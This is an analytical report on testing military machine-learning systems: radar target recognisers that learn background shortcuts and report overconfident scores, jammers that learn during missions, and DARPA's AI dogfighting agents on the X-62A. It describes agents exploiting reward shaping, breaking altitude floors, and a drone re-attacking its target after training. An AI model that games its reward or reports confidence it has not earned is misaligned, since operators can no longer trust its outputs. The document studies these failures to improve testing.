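| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random division | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Position of the blanked square only | not applicable | 5.2 | 5.2 |
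| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A larger and more varied image set did not remove the shortcut as long as training and test images came from the same scenes. On new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 points.

Still, the network scored 30.8%, far below its 94.7% on the scenes it had trained on, so the background accounts for only part of the loss. The control is also imperfect. Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide, but a typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the square is still ground or shadow.

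Pre-training on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, pre-trained on about 180,000 of them, scored 16.8% on whole images of new scenes. The ranking of the two networks means little, because it is reversed in the official results for the set. But the official scores for networks using ordinary brightness images range only from 12.9% to 33.6%, so the large drop is not unique to Shaya's training.

Changing the depression angle similarly reduced accuracy. Shaya trained every network on the same number of images and tested it at angles absent from its training images. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy. MSTAR's standard test could not have revealed these effects because its training and test angles differ by only 2°.

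### Training on simulated images

Early recognisers trained only on simulated images did poorly on measured ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory later released SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs measured MSTAR images with simulated images of the same ten targets. Researchers have trained networks entirely on SAMPLE's simulated images and scored above 90% on measured ones.

That result is better than it looks beside MSTAR's 99%, because a network that was not trained on images of the real grass cannot have memorised it, provided the simulated ground contains no trace of the patch where each vehicle stood. But the simulation was made to match vehicles that the laboratory had already measured, and the laboratory would have no such measurements of an opponent's new launcher.

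Real images can also influence such a network without being in the training set. Suppose a team tries 30 kinds of network with 6 ways of preparing the images, and keeps the one of the 180 combinations that scores best on the real test images. Its score will be too high, because the team used the same test to choose it.

Sandia has gone further towards use. In *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, Bray and Erteza (2021) describe an identifier that needs no real training data, in a system for an Army demonstration that covered 34 military vehicles. The identifier matches images to templates by the relative brightness of their pixels, so errors in the radar's overall brightness setting matter less. In their slides, they place Sandia's radar target recognition at technology readiness level 9, the top of the scale, and mention the F-35 fighter. They don't report how often the identifier is correct on measured radar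 images of vehicles, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy it loses by training on simulated data.

### Vehicles missing from the training set

In a small experiment, Bray and Erteza also trained a network to separate vehicles from natural clutter using nine of the ten MSTAR classes, then tested it on the tenth, a bulldozer. The network marked all 274 bulldozer images as targets.

Marking a bulldozer as a target is a success for detection, because the network had learned something general about vehicles, but it is a false alarm for a pilot looking for launchers. A later stage has to reject the bulldozer, and the Lincoln Laboratory recogniser of 1997 often failed to reject the Humvee. The background may also have helped the network, since each MSTAR vehicle sits in the centre of its image.

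Garza and colleagues, of Lockheed Martin and Bedrock Research, tried to recognise unfamiliar ships without any labels. Their network learned from 132,508 pieces of satellite radar imagery by filling in hidden parts. They gave it 70 images of military ships and about 1,000 of other ships, then plotted images with similar internal representations close together. Most of the military ships appeared apart from the rest.

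They show this in a picture, without an error rate, and MSTAR suggests another explanation. The network may have grouped the military ships partly by the quays and water around them, since at least some of the ships were in one port, Hong Kong, while the imagery as a whole covered ports around the world. Running civilian ships from the same berths through the network would help to show whether it was responding to the ships or to their surroundings.

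Training data can also lack a vehicle at just one angle. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 classes had training images at both 15° and 60°, and the other 10 had them only at 15°. At 60°, the network named those 10 classes correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no class had training images at that angle. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the other 30 classes, probably because it had learned to associate steep images with those classes. It named those 30 classes correctly 68.6% of the time, so an overall score would have partly hidden the problem.

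### The Air Force trial of 2021

The best-known military example comes from a few remarks made in December 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. He described a test of an experimental target recogniser. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes him, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) published a summary.

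The developers first gave the software data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the software was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data.

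The 90% is therefore not the software's accuracy before the change. Defense One says only that the software had performed well under perfect conditions. The remark could mean either an average confidence of 90% or high confidence on nine images in ten.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Simpson's account gives no way to separate their effects. Shaya's results show that a change of angle can be enough to cut a radar recogniser's accuracy to about 25%, but Simpson did not say whether these sensors were radars. He also did not give the number of images, the list of possible answers, or how the software calculated its confidence. Without the list of answers, outsiders cannot tell how far 25% is above guessing. The trial is good evidence that this kind of failure occurs in military software, but it is almost no help in estimating how often.

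### Calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every value of c that it gives. Of all the images it labels with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. This is separate from accuracy. A recogniser that is right only 25% of the time can be well calibrated if it reports about 25% confidence, and an operator would then know to ignore it.

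Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser is tested on 1,000 images. It assigns 95% confidence to its answers on 800 of them and gets 760 right. It assigns 70% confidence to its answers on the other 200 and gets 140 right. Its accuracy equals its confidence in both groups, so it is calibrated. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 90%.

Now the sensor moves overhead. On 1,000 new images, the recogniser gives 95% confidence on 700 and gets 210 of them right, and it gives 70% confidence on the other 300 and gets 60 right. Its accuracy has fallen to 27%, but its average confidence is still 87.5%. This mismatch is usually summarised by the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's size. The error was zero on the test set and is now 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.30) + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.20), or about 0.6.

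Suppose also that an analyst accepts any label above 90% confidence and checks the rest. On the test set, this rule lets through 40 mistakes in 800 images. After the shift, it lets through 490 in 700.

Many networks calculate confidence in a way that can keep it high even for a strange image. The network gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the scores. Scores of 4 and 1.8 give 90%. If a strange image resembles both classes much less, and the scores drop to 1 and −1.2, the gap is still 2.2 and the confidence is still 90%. The formula measures how much better one known class fits than the other, not how well either fits.

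Developers often correct calibration by dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. That would change nothing here, because the held-out images come from the old conditions, where confidence already matched accuracy perfectly. Developers would need labelled images taken from overhead.

Calibration can also fail when the images look as expected. Bray and Erteza note that the older Sandia identifier could not calculate confidence correctly without knowing the ratio of targets to confusers, which are objects that resemble targets. The launcher alarms in the earlier example had this problem, because launchers were much rarer in the field than on the range.

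### How far better testing can fix this

A developer could fairly reply that these are failures of data collection and test design, and that better tests found every one of them. The new-scene test revealed a drop of 74 points, and nobody had to fly a mission. Background-only and vehicle-only controls require two extra training runs, and Shaya recommends publishing their results beside every score. The Air Force learned of its recogniser's failure in an experiment, where such failures should be found.

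The reply is stronger on diagnosing the problem than on fixing it. One remedy is to cut the vehicle out of its background, but according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), this can lose details of the target and adds complexity. In Shaya's new scenes, seven in ten vehicles were still misidentified when most of the background was hidden.

Collecting more varied data helps only with variations that someone can arrange. Five scenes and four angles make 20 combinations for each vehicle. Adding snow, camouflage nets and fuel drums, each present or absent, makes 160. A company developing a self-driving car mostly lacks pictures of streets and pedestrians, which it can go out and film. Defense One points out that Chinese and Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every side.

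If developers repeatedly change the network after seeing its results on the held-out city scene, that scene gradually becomes part of the training process and a less reliable test. Testers need some conditions that the developers never see, and they need to replace them after use.

For unfamiliar angles, Shaya proposes a simple safeguard that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. The radar's settings include its depression angle, so the system can compare that angle with the angle of the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle and send the picture to an analyst if the gap is large. This would probably have caught a change like the one in the Air Force trial, if the system had kept a record of its training angles. The radar's settings don't show whether there is a new camouflage net or an unknown vehicle, so the software has to detect these from the image, and testers have to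 measure how often it misses them.

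## BLADE and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures: systems that learn during a mission

The recognisers described so far stop learning when training ends, so a pilot uses the same software that the testers scored. DARPA also ran two electronic warfare programmes whose software had to keep learning during a mission. Electronic warfare includes jamming an opponent's radios and radars. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), which DARPA opened to proposals in July 2010, aimed to jam unfamiliar radio networks. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed in July 2012 to protect aircraft from unfamiliar radars.

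### Why a fixed library was too slow

A conventional jammer relies on a library of countermeasures to known signals. Defense One's *DARPA's 'smart jammer' to throw enemy off balance* (2011) explains that engineers have to record an enemy signal before they can counter it. They then design a countermeasure in a laboratory and load it into the jammer, which transmits it when it receives a matching signal.

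IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* describes the main jamming techniques. Spot jamming concentrates power on one frequency, while barrage jamming spreads it more thinly across many. In deception jamming, the jammer sends back altered copies of the radar's pulses, so the radar calculates a false distance or speed.

In March 2014, DARPA wrote that a preprogrammed countermeasure against a radar could take "many months" to develop. By May 2017, it had changed this estimate to years. Such delays were tolerable when a radar's behaviour depended on its hardware, because an opponent also needed years to change it. A digital radar can behave differently after a software update, or from one minute to the next. The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* describes research on a radar that learns where interference occurs and reshapes its signal to fit the clear frequencies.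 An enemy radar that did this could avoid a jammer's frequencies as well as those of a mobile-phone mast.

BLADE's targets were flexible in the same way. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010), they included battlefield radios, command networks and the mobile phones that insurgents used to set off roadside bombs.

### The learning loop

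DARPA lists four tasks for ARC, and BLADE's were much the same. With the update that makes it a learning system, the loop has five steps:

1. Observe. The software separates the unknown signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral signals around it.
2. Characterise. It infers what the transmitter is doing and how dangerous it is. A radar that is tracking the aircraft is more urgent than one that is searching the sky.
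3. Try a countermeasure. BLADE's software looked for a signal that would disrupt the network as much as possible with as little transmitting as possible.
4. Measure the effect, using whatever changes in the enemy's transmissions the jammer can receive.
5. Update the estimates of what works, and go round again.

A simple update rule, which is not necessarily the one that either programme used, is

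Q′ = Q + ½(r − Q)

where Q is the estimated chance that a technique works, Q′ is the new estimate, and r is 1 if the technique seemed to work and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a jammer starts with estimates of 0.6 for spot jamming, 0.5 for barrage and 0.4 for deception, and always transmits the technique with the highest estimate. It meets a new radar and tries spot jamming, which fails, so that estimate drops to 0.3. Barrage is now highest. It works, and its estimate rises to 0.75.

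The weak step is measuring the effect, because the jammer has no access to the enemy's screen. If a radar stops tracking, the jamming may have worked, or the radar may have been about to change mode anyway. Suppose one technique in five works against a certain radar, a working technique produces a visible change 80% of the time, and a useless one coincides with a change 30% of the time. After one apparent success, the probability that the technique works is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. A second success raises it to 64% if the coincidences are independent, which they won't be if the radar changes mode on a regular schedule.

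### Laboratory, range and flight

BLADE's developers built libraries of threat signals in fiscal 2013. The following year they tested prototypes in a laboratory against radio networks that could change frequency. The government supplied these networks, so the developers could not choose easy ones. They also ran ground tests at the Army's Electronic Proving Ground at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in the open air, where a jammer has to cope with reflections and other people's transmissions. DARPA reported that the software had judged its own effect accurately in real time, but gave no error rate.

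RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) reproduces a Lockheed Martin release announcing flight tests of BLADE. Engineers flew the software for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft, and jammed military radios, mobile phones and datalinks. The test signals were instrumented, so testers could compare the software's estimate of its effect with the network's actual losses. Lockheed Martin claimed that BLADE countered threats "in minutes, not months", but didn't say how many networks it faced, what share it jammed or how long each one took.

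Recordings were enough for ARC's teams to test whether their software could characterise a radar, which they did in fiscal 2014. But a recorded radar cannot react to jamming, so the teams developed closed-loop tests, in which a simulated radar receives the jammer's output and changes its behaviour in response. By fiscal 2016 they were running these tests with real electronic-warfare equipment against computer models of adaptive radars that opponents might build in future. DARPA reported that the prototypes operated effectively against "unanticipated or ambiguous" signals.

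"Unanticipated" here means that the signals were new to the software, although someone on the test team had thought of them. A model of a future enemy radar is also a guess. If its builders assume that the radar drops its track when jamming succeeds, the software will do well in the test by relying on that assumption.

In I-Connect007's *BAE Systems Extends Cognitive Electronic Warfare Development for DARPA*, Louis Trebaol, the programme manager at BAE Systems, one of the contractors, said the next phase would test ARC against the most advanced radars in the American inventory. These radars have the quirks of real equipment, but an opponent's radars may be designed differently.

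DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) still listed open-air tests as planned for fiscal 2018. The 2019 edition has no account of them and records only that ARC had "transitioned" to Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps airborne systems. Funding in the budget books totals about $98 million for ARC over fiscal 2013 to 2018 and $39 million for BLADE over fiscal 2013 to 2015.

### After the handovers

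A transition is a handover to another organisation, which may or may not field the result. DARPA gave BLADE's second-phase software to a Navy centre at Crane, Indiana, for the SHARP project, and planned to pass components to an Army research directorate in 2015. The budget books don't identify any aircraft that carries ARC.

The Army effectively scrapped its long-range airborne and ground jammers in the summer of 2025 and intended to start again in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army will seek new airborne jammer, lightweight ground EW in 2026* (2025). It is unclear whether either jammer was meant to use BLADE's software.

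The closest thing to a successor is the Air Force's Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare programme. HigherGov's summary of the budget line, *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*, lists a first request of $44.3 million for fiscal 2026 and says the Air Force aims to make it a formal acquisition programme by fiscal 2028. The summary doesn't mention BLADE or ARC. The work includes a study of alternative approaches, which suggests that the Air Force had not settled on a design six years after DARPA reported handing over ARC.

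L3Harris (2026) announced one autonomous electronic-warfare demonstration in March 2026, with the drone company Shield AI, and another in April, with a system called Deceptor. Neither announcement is evidence of learning in flight, because an autonomous jammer may only choose from a fixed library. Any results that do show it may be classified. Robins Air Force Base's draft *2026 EWA Conference Program* (2026) lists an Air Force Research Laboratory talk on cognitive electronic warfare as Secret.

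In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a trade journal's summary of a podcast, the specialist Karen Zita Haigh says that acquisition, contracting and divisions between the services delay adoption more than any gap in the science. She is probably right about much of the delay, but a test authority also has a technical reason to hesitate, because a jammer that learns during a mission will have changed since it was tested.

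### A test certifies one state

Let θ stand for everything in the software that learning can alter. In the example above, θ is the three estimates, and testers evaluate the jammer at θ₀ = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). In the field, the jammer receives a signal x, takes an action a and observes a result r, and its learning rule U produces

θ₁ = U(θ₀, x, a, r).

Testing the jammer with parameters θ₀ puts no bound on how often it will fail after an update changes them to θ₁, unless testers know how far one update can change its behaviour.

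Suppose that on the test range the jammer defeated an older radar at the first attempt every time, because spot jamming works against it. After the jammer meets the new radar, its estimates are 0.3 for spot jamming, 0.75 for barrage and 0.4 for deception. When it meets the older radar again, it tries barrage, then deception, then barrage again, and all three attempts fail before it tries spot jamming on the fourth. The software has no fault and learned correctly from the new radar, but its perfect score on the range no longer applies.

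A better design would keep separate estimates for each type of radar, but it would then have to tell the types apart, which is the recognition problem again.

Testers cannot check every state either. Each attempt has two possible results, so 20 attempts can leave even this tiny jammer in any of about a million states. Jammers that behaved identically in tests will start to behave differently as their aircraft meet different signals. The opponent also has some control over what a jammer learns, since a radar crew could pretend to lose track whenever it uses a technique that doesn't work.

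### Freezing, limiting, retesting

Freezing θ before use makes the test valid again, but it gives up the ability DARPA was paying for. A compromise is to let the jammer learn during one engagement and then restore θ₀. Testers then need to study only a few minutes of learning from a known starting point. However, the jammer repeats its early mistakes every time it meets the same radar, until engineers add what it learned to the tested version.

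Engineers can also limit the actions the software is permitted to take, and such a limit can hold whatever state the software is in. A patent document, *Realtime Selection of Electronic Countermeasures Against Unknown, Ambiguous or Unresponsive Radar Threats*, describes a system that picks a countermeasure from a library of pre-verified ones and fills in its settings. Engineers have verified these against known radars, so they may not work against a new one. Limits are much better at preventing harm than at ensuring that a countermeasure works. If engineers block the frequencies that friendly aircraft use for their radios, the jammer cannot transmit on them, whatever it learns. A separate monitor, like those in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, could enforce such a limit in flight. The limits have to cover the settings too, since a permitted technique can do damage on the wrong frequency.

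Retesting each update is the most familiar remedy, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests when a system changes. Retesting suits software that changes a few times a year. Lockheed Martin writes in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* that teaching the Navy's Aegis system about a new threat used to take weeks or months, because each software update needed extensive certification and testing. The company now promotes machine learning that adapts without a lengthy upgrade. That removes the delay, but Lockheed Martin says the testing was needed because crews in combat can't risk a software glitch, and that reason applies equally to changes the system learns.

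If a jammer updates its software every few seconds, a test team cannot check each update before the jammer uses it. The crew could instead record signals during a mission and have engineers retrain the software, rerun the old tests, and load the new version for the next mission. The largest part of the Air Force's new programme is a pipeline for moving electronic attack software quickly from laboratories to operational systems. This looks more like a way to update a jammer's library faster than a jammer that learns in flight, and it would be far easier to validate.

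### Testing the learning procedure

Testers can test the rule that produces the states instead of testing a single state. Each trial is a learning episode in which the jammer starts from θ₀ and meets a threat that its developers have never seen. Testers record how long it takes to find an effective countermeasure and what it disrupts on the way. They then run regression tests on familiar threats to check whether it has got worse at countering them. By the same calculation as for the demonstration flights, 300 episodes without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

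But the calculation needs a fair sample of threats, and nobody can sample radars that an opponent has not yet designed. Episodes on one aircraft may also be weak evidence about another. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, from SwRI, an Air Force research contractor, warns that methods which learn directly from raw signals are highly sensitive to changes in surroundings and hardware.

The most defensible approach is probably to set fixed limits to prevent harm, restore the jammer to its tested state after each engagement, and test whole episodes to estimate how often the learning succeeds. Testers could then say with confidence what the jammer will never do, and with less confidence how well it will work.

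### When a wrong choice is tolerable

Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, argued that electronic warfare was an excellent place to develop artificial intelligence. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, he pointed out that the software does not control a lethal system and that a bad decision can be "corrected almost immediately". He accepted full autonomy only within "the right constrained profile".

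His argument holds if the jammer has time to try again. Suppose each attempt takes four seconds and has an independent one-in-five chance of working. A jammer with five minutes to work against a radio network gets 75 attempts and will almost certainly succeed. With 20 seconds against a missile radar, it gets five attempts, and all five fail 33% of the time. Against a phone that triggers a roadside bomb, it may get only one. The times are invented, but a speaker in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* warned that unfamiliar transmitters can be lethal in less than a minute. She was arguing for letting software decide in the field, but her warning is also a reason to doubt that "minutes, not months" is fast enough to protect an aircraft.

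Failed attempts also carry risks. "Once you emit, you are a target," Laurence Mixon, a senior Army electronic-warfare official, told Breaking Defense. A jammer that tries one technique after another gives an opponent more chances to locate it. If it mistakes a neutral signal for a hostile one, it may jam an ambulance service or an airport.

Still, people can usually restore a jammed radio link by switching the jammer off, whereas a missile strike on the wrong vehicle is permanent. If a recogniser labels a bus as a launcher and a pilot destroys it, the system can get the correct label only after someone has examined the wreck.

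## Air Combat Evolution: flying a learned pilot in a real aircraft

In 2019 DARPA began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to let machine-learning software fly a fighter in a dogfight, meaning combat between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. The software started in simulators, and by September 2023 it was flying a modified F-16, the X-62A, against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to DARPA's *ACE* programme page, the aim is to increase trust in combat autonomy. DARPA used dogfighting mainly as a hard test problem and hoped to apply the lessons to other aircraft and missions.

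### The simulated trials of 2020

DARPA first held a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams each had less than a year to develop an agent (software that chooses actions) to fly a simulated F-16. At the first trial, in late 2019, the agents struggled even to fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. At the final in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other finalists and then defeated an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. It won by turning hard from the start and taking shots from steep angles.

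Lockheed Martin's agent came second. Its developers, Pope, Ide and colleagues, describe the design in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) and report that the agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

The simulator made the task much easier than real combat. It gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of its opponent, with no sensor errors. Nobody had to fire a gun either. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a rate per second of

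(3000 − d)/2500

where d is the distance in feet, between 500 and 3,000. A match ended when one aircraft had taken too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, or after 300 seconds. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, called it a "limited environment".

### How the agent learned

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. Lockheed's agent set the simulated controls and throttle 50 times a second. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, and training adjusts it to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

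r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The jammer in the earlier example got a result after every attempt. A pilot may have to turn for ten seconds before getting a shot, so the training has to give some credit to the turn. It does this by learning an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Each time the agent acts, the training program moves the estimate towards

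r + γV(s′)

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose a turn earns nothing at once but leads to a position worth 10. With γ at 0.99, the target for the turn is 9.9. The step before it then has a target of about 9.8, and over many matches the value of a shot spreads back to the manoeuvres that set it up.

Lockheed used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At 50 steps a second, a reward five seconds away counts for 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8%, of an immediate one, so a policy trained this way favours short-term gains. But the team trained three such policies, each with a different style of fighting, and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. For the fourth policy, five seconds is 50 steps, so the same reward counts for 61%.

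The simulator's own reward was the damage done, and a beginner almost never does any. The developers therefore added smaller rewards, with advice from fighter pilots, for pointing the nose at the opponent and for getting behind it. They also subtracted points for flying low:

4 × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))]

where h is the height in feet. The penalty is close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200, so it grows well before the aircraft reaches the 1,000-foot floor.

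A penalty discourages an action but does not rule it out. Pope and colleagues evaluated 13 versions of the agent in 300 matches each, and in 30 of those 3,900 matches the agent lost by flying below the altitude floor.

The agent practised against easy scripted opponents until it won more than half its matches. The training program then added tougher opponents, including earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' entries, and most often chose those the agent struggled to beat. The three flying policies took up to a month to train.

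The developers also found that the same software could win a match on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical match on another. The outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding, but the differences built up over thousands of steps. The developers dealt with this by training on truncated numbers. A tester who ran the agent on only one type of processor would have missed the problem.

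### Into the X-62A

DARPA had planned to try the agents next on small-scale aircraft, but it went directly to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California can program to handle like other aircraft. Skipping the small-scale phase saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

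The flights began in December 2022. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights in 16 days, shared between ACE and an Air Force programme for longer-range combat. Every opponent was simulated. Four organisations flew different agents for ACE, and engineers could switch between sets of software in minutes.

The dogfights with a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The agent first defended, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a possible collision.

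The aircraft's main protection was a system of "safety trips" that the Air Force had proved in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school did not change this system when it installed the new agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but still rated every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight.

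The safety pilots could also switch the agent off, though they never had to during the dogfights. A pilot who needs a few tenths of a second to react has little margin when there is only a second to spare, so the team also set rules to keep the aircraft apart. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes a minimum height of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Breaking either limit would end the engagement. The AlphaDogfight simulator gave the most damage at 500 feet, so keeping its scoring would have trained agents to break the separation rule.

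Before a flight, Shield AI expected an agent to "kill" its opponent in more than 90% of matches it started with an advantage and to "die" in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. Engineers then ran the agent on the real aircraft's hardware on the ground.

ACE also studied whether pilots trusted the agents. In two-seat L-29 jets at the University of Iowa, test pilots managed a wider battle while an agent handled the close fighting, and sensors recorded the pilots' physical responses for signs of trust. DARPA wants to measure, calibrate and increase this trust. Calibrating it is a safer goal than increasing it, because a pilot who trusts an agent more than its record justifies is worse off than one who keeps checking it.

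### Where the simulator was wrong

In their simulated fights, the agents had no rules against breaking the aircraft, which was an obvious omission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers added the structural limits before the live flights.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then ran ACE, said in 2023 that the first flights revealed some other differences from the simulations but no major problems. In an example from Shield AI, test pilots found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance. Engineers built the limit into training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no figures.

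*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a clearer case in a smaller aircraft, a drone trained to fly into a target. Every simulated run ended at interception. Real flights continued, and after passing through a virtual target the drone sometimes turned sharply to attack it again. More simulated runs could not have revealed this, because each would have ended before the fault appeared.

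The Air Force has not published the score of the 2023 dogfights. Officials withheld it on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), and Hefron said asking who won misses much of what the team tested. His point is fair for a programme about safe flight, but an air force deciding whether to buy such an agent would need to know how often it wins.

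### What 21 clean flights can show

Kohler's account for the Air Force and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) both report 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop, citing a Department of Defense update, dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights. If so, the programme flew more than 21 in total.

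The earlier calculation for ten demonstration flights works for any number. If n independent flights all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 21 flights, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13%. The true rate may be far lower, but the flights alone are not enough to rule out a failure in about one flight in eight. When the number of flights, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

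| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Heron's 5–0 win over the F-16 pilot |
| 21 | 13% | X-62A flights |
| 300 | 1.0% | Matches in which Lockheed's final entry never hit the floor |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | None |

The top row shows that beating a human champion does not mean an agent will reliably beat other opponents. Lockheed's agent also beat its human opponent 5–0, but it lost 57 of its 300 evaluation matches (19%) against other software.

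At ACE's pace of 21 flights in ten months, 2,995 flights would take about 120 years. A single failure would raise the number of flights required to about 4,700. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is also a modest requirement. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft, and if each flew 100 times a year, that rate would still mean 100 failures a year.

The calculation also needs a definition of failure. Public accounts of the X-62A support "no crash" and "no pilot had to take over", but they don't include how often the safety trips activated or how many fights the agent lost. The 13% therefore applies to the agent, the safety trips and the pilots together, and an agent on its own could have a much higher failure rate.

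### Changed software, chosen tests and simulated hours

The most serious objection to counting all 21 flights together is that 100,000 lines of code changed, an average of nearly 5,000 a flight. Different companies' agents also took turns flying. A strict tester would count only the flights of the final version. If that version flew only once, the upper bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative.

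That is too strict if most changes fixed faults, as they presumably did. But adding up the flights assumes that no change introduced a worse fault, which only regression tests can support. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of how much the behaviour changed. A one-line change to the reward can produce a very different pilot, and retraining may alter millions of parameters without changing any code. The safety trips stayed the same throughout, so adding up the flights is reasonable for them.

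The test points were not representative of combat. The team rightly started with easier manoeuvres, and flew over its own range against pilots who followed agreed rules. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. A bound calculated from these flights does not apply to those conditions.

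Deliberately difficult tests can provide stronger evidence than ordinary ones. In September 2024 a human pilot flew the X-62A with Guardrails, software that steps in when a command would take the aircraft past a safety limit. At some test points the pilot tried to force the aircraft past the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 19% on the failure rate. The bound would be the same for 14 gentle tests, because the formula does not include test difficulty.

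Each X-62A flight also contained several test points. These add evidence, but less than the same number of independent tests would, because points on one flight share the same software and weather. If each flight had ten, there would be 210 in all. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of points per flight and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.5, the 210 points are worth about 38 independent ones, and the bound is 7.5%, compared with 1.4% if all 210 were independent.

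Shield AI says its agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day. If a finished agent flew a million of them without a failure, that would put the rate of failures the simulator can reproduce below about 3 in a million. It would not limit the rate of failures the simulator cannot reproduce, such as the drone's second attack, so the upper bound on their rate would still be the 13% from real flights.

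Testers can still use simulation to strengthen the case if they compare it closely with flight. A real flight yields thousands of measurements of speed, height and turn rate as well as a pass or fail. If these match the simulator's predictions, testers have more reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions. If they judge that the clean record in simulation is worth 100 real flights, adding those to the 21 actual flights lowers the bound to 2.4%. The result depends on that judgement, and someone who counted the record as only ten flights would get 9%.

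Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told reporters in 2024 that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The X-62A could fly because a certified pilot and an older, trusted system were ready to take over.

### From one aircraft to a fleet

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), moves from dogfights to combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft on each side. At that distance pilots rely on sensors, so an agent will no longer receive its opponent's exact position. It may have to act on radar reports that contain false alarms, like those the recognisers described earlier produced. AIR's researchers also plan to study conditions that change after training.

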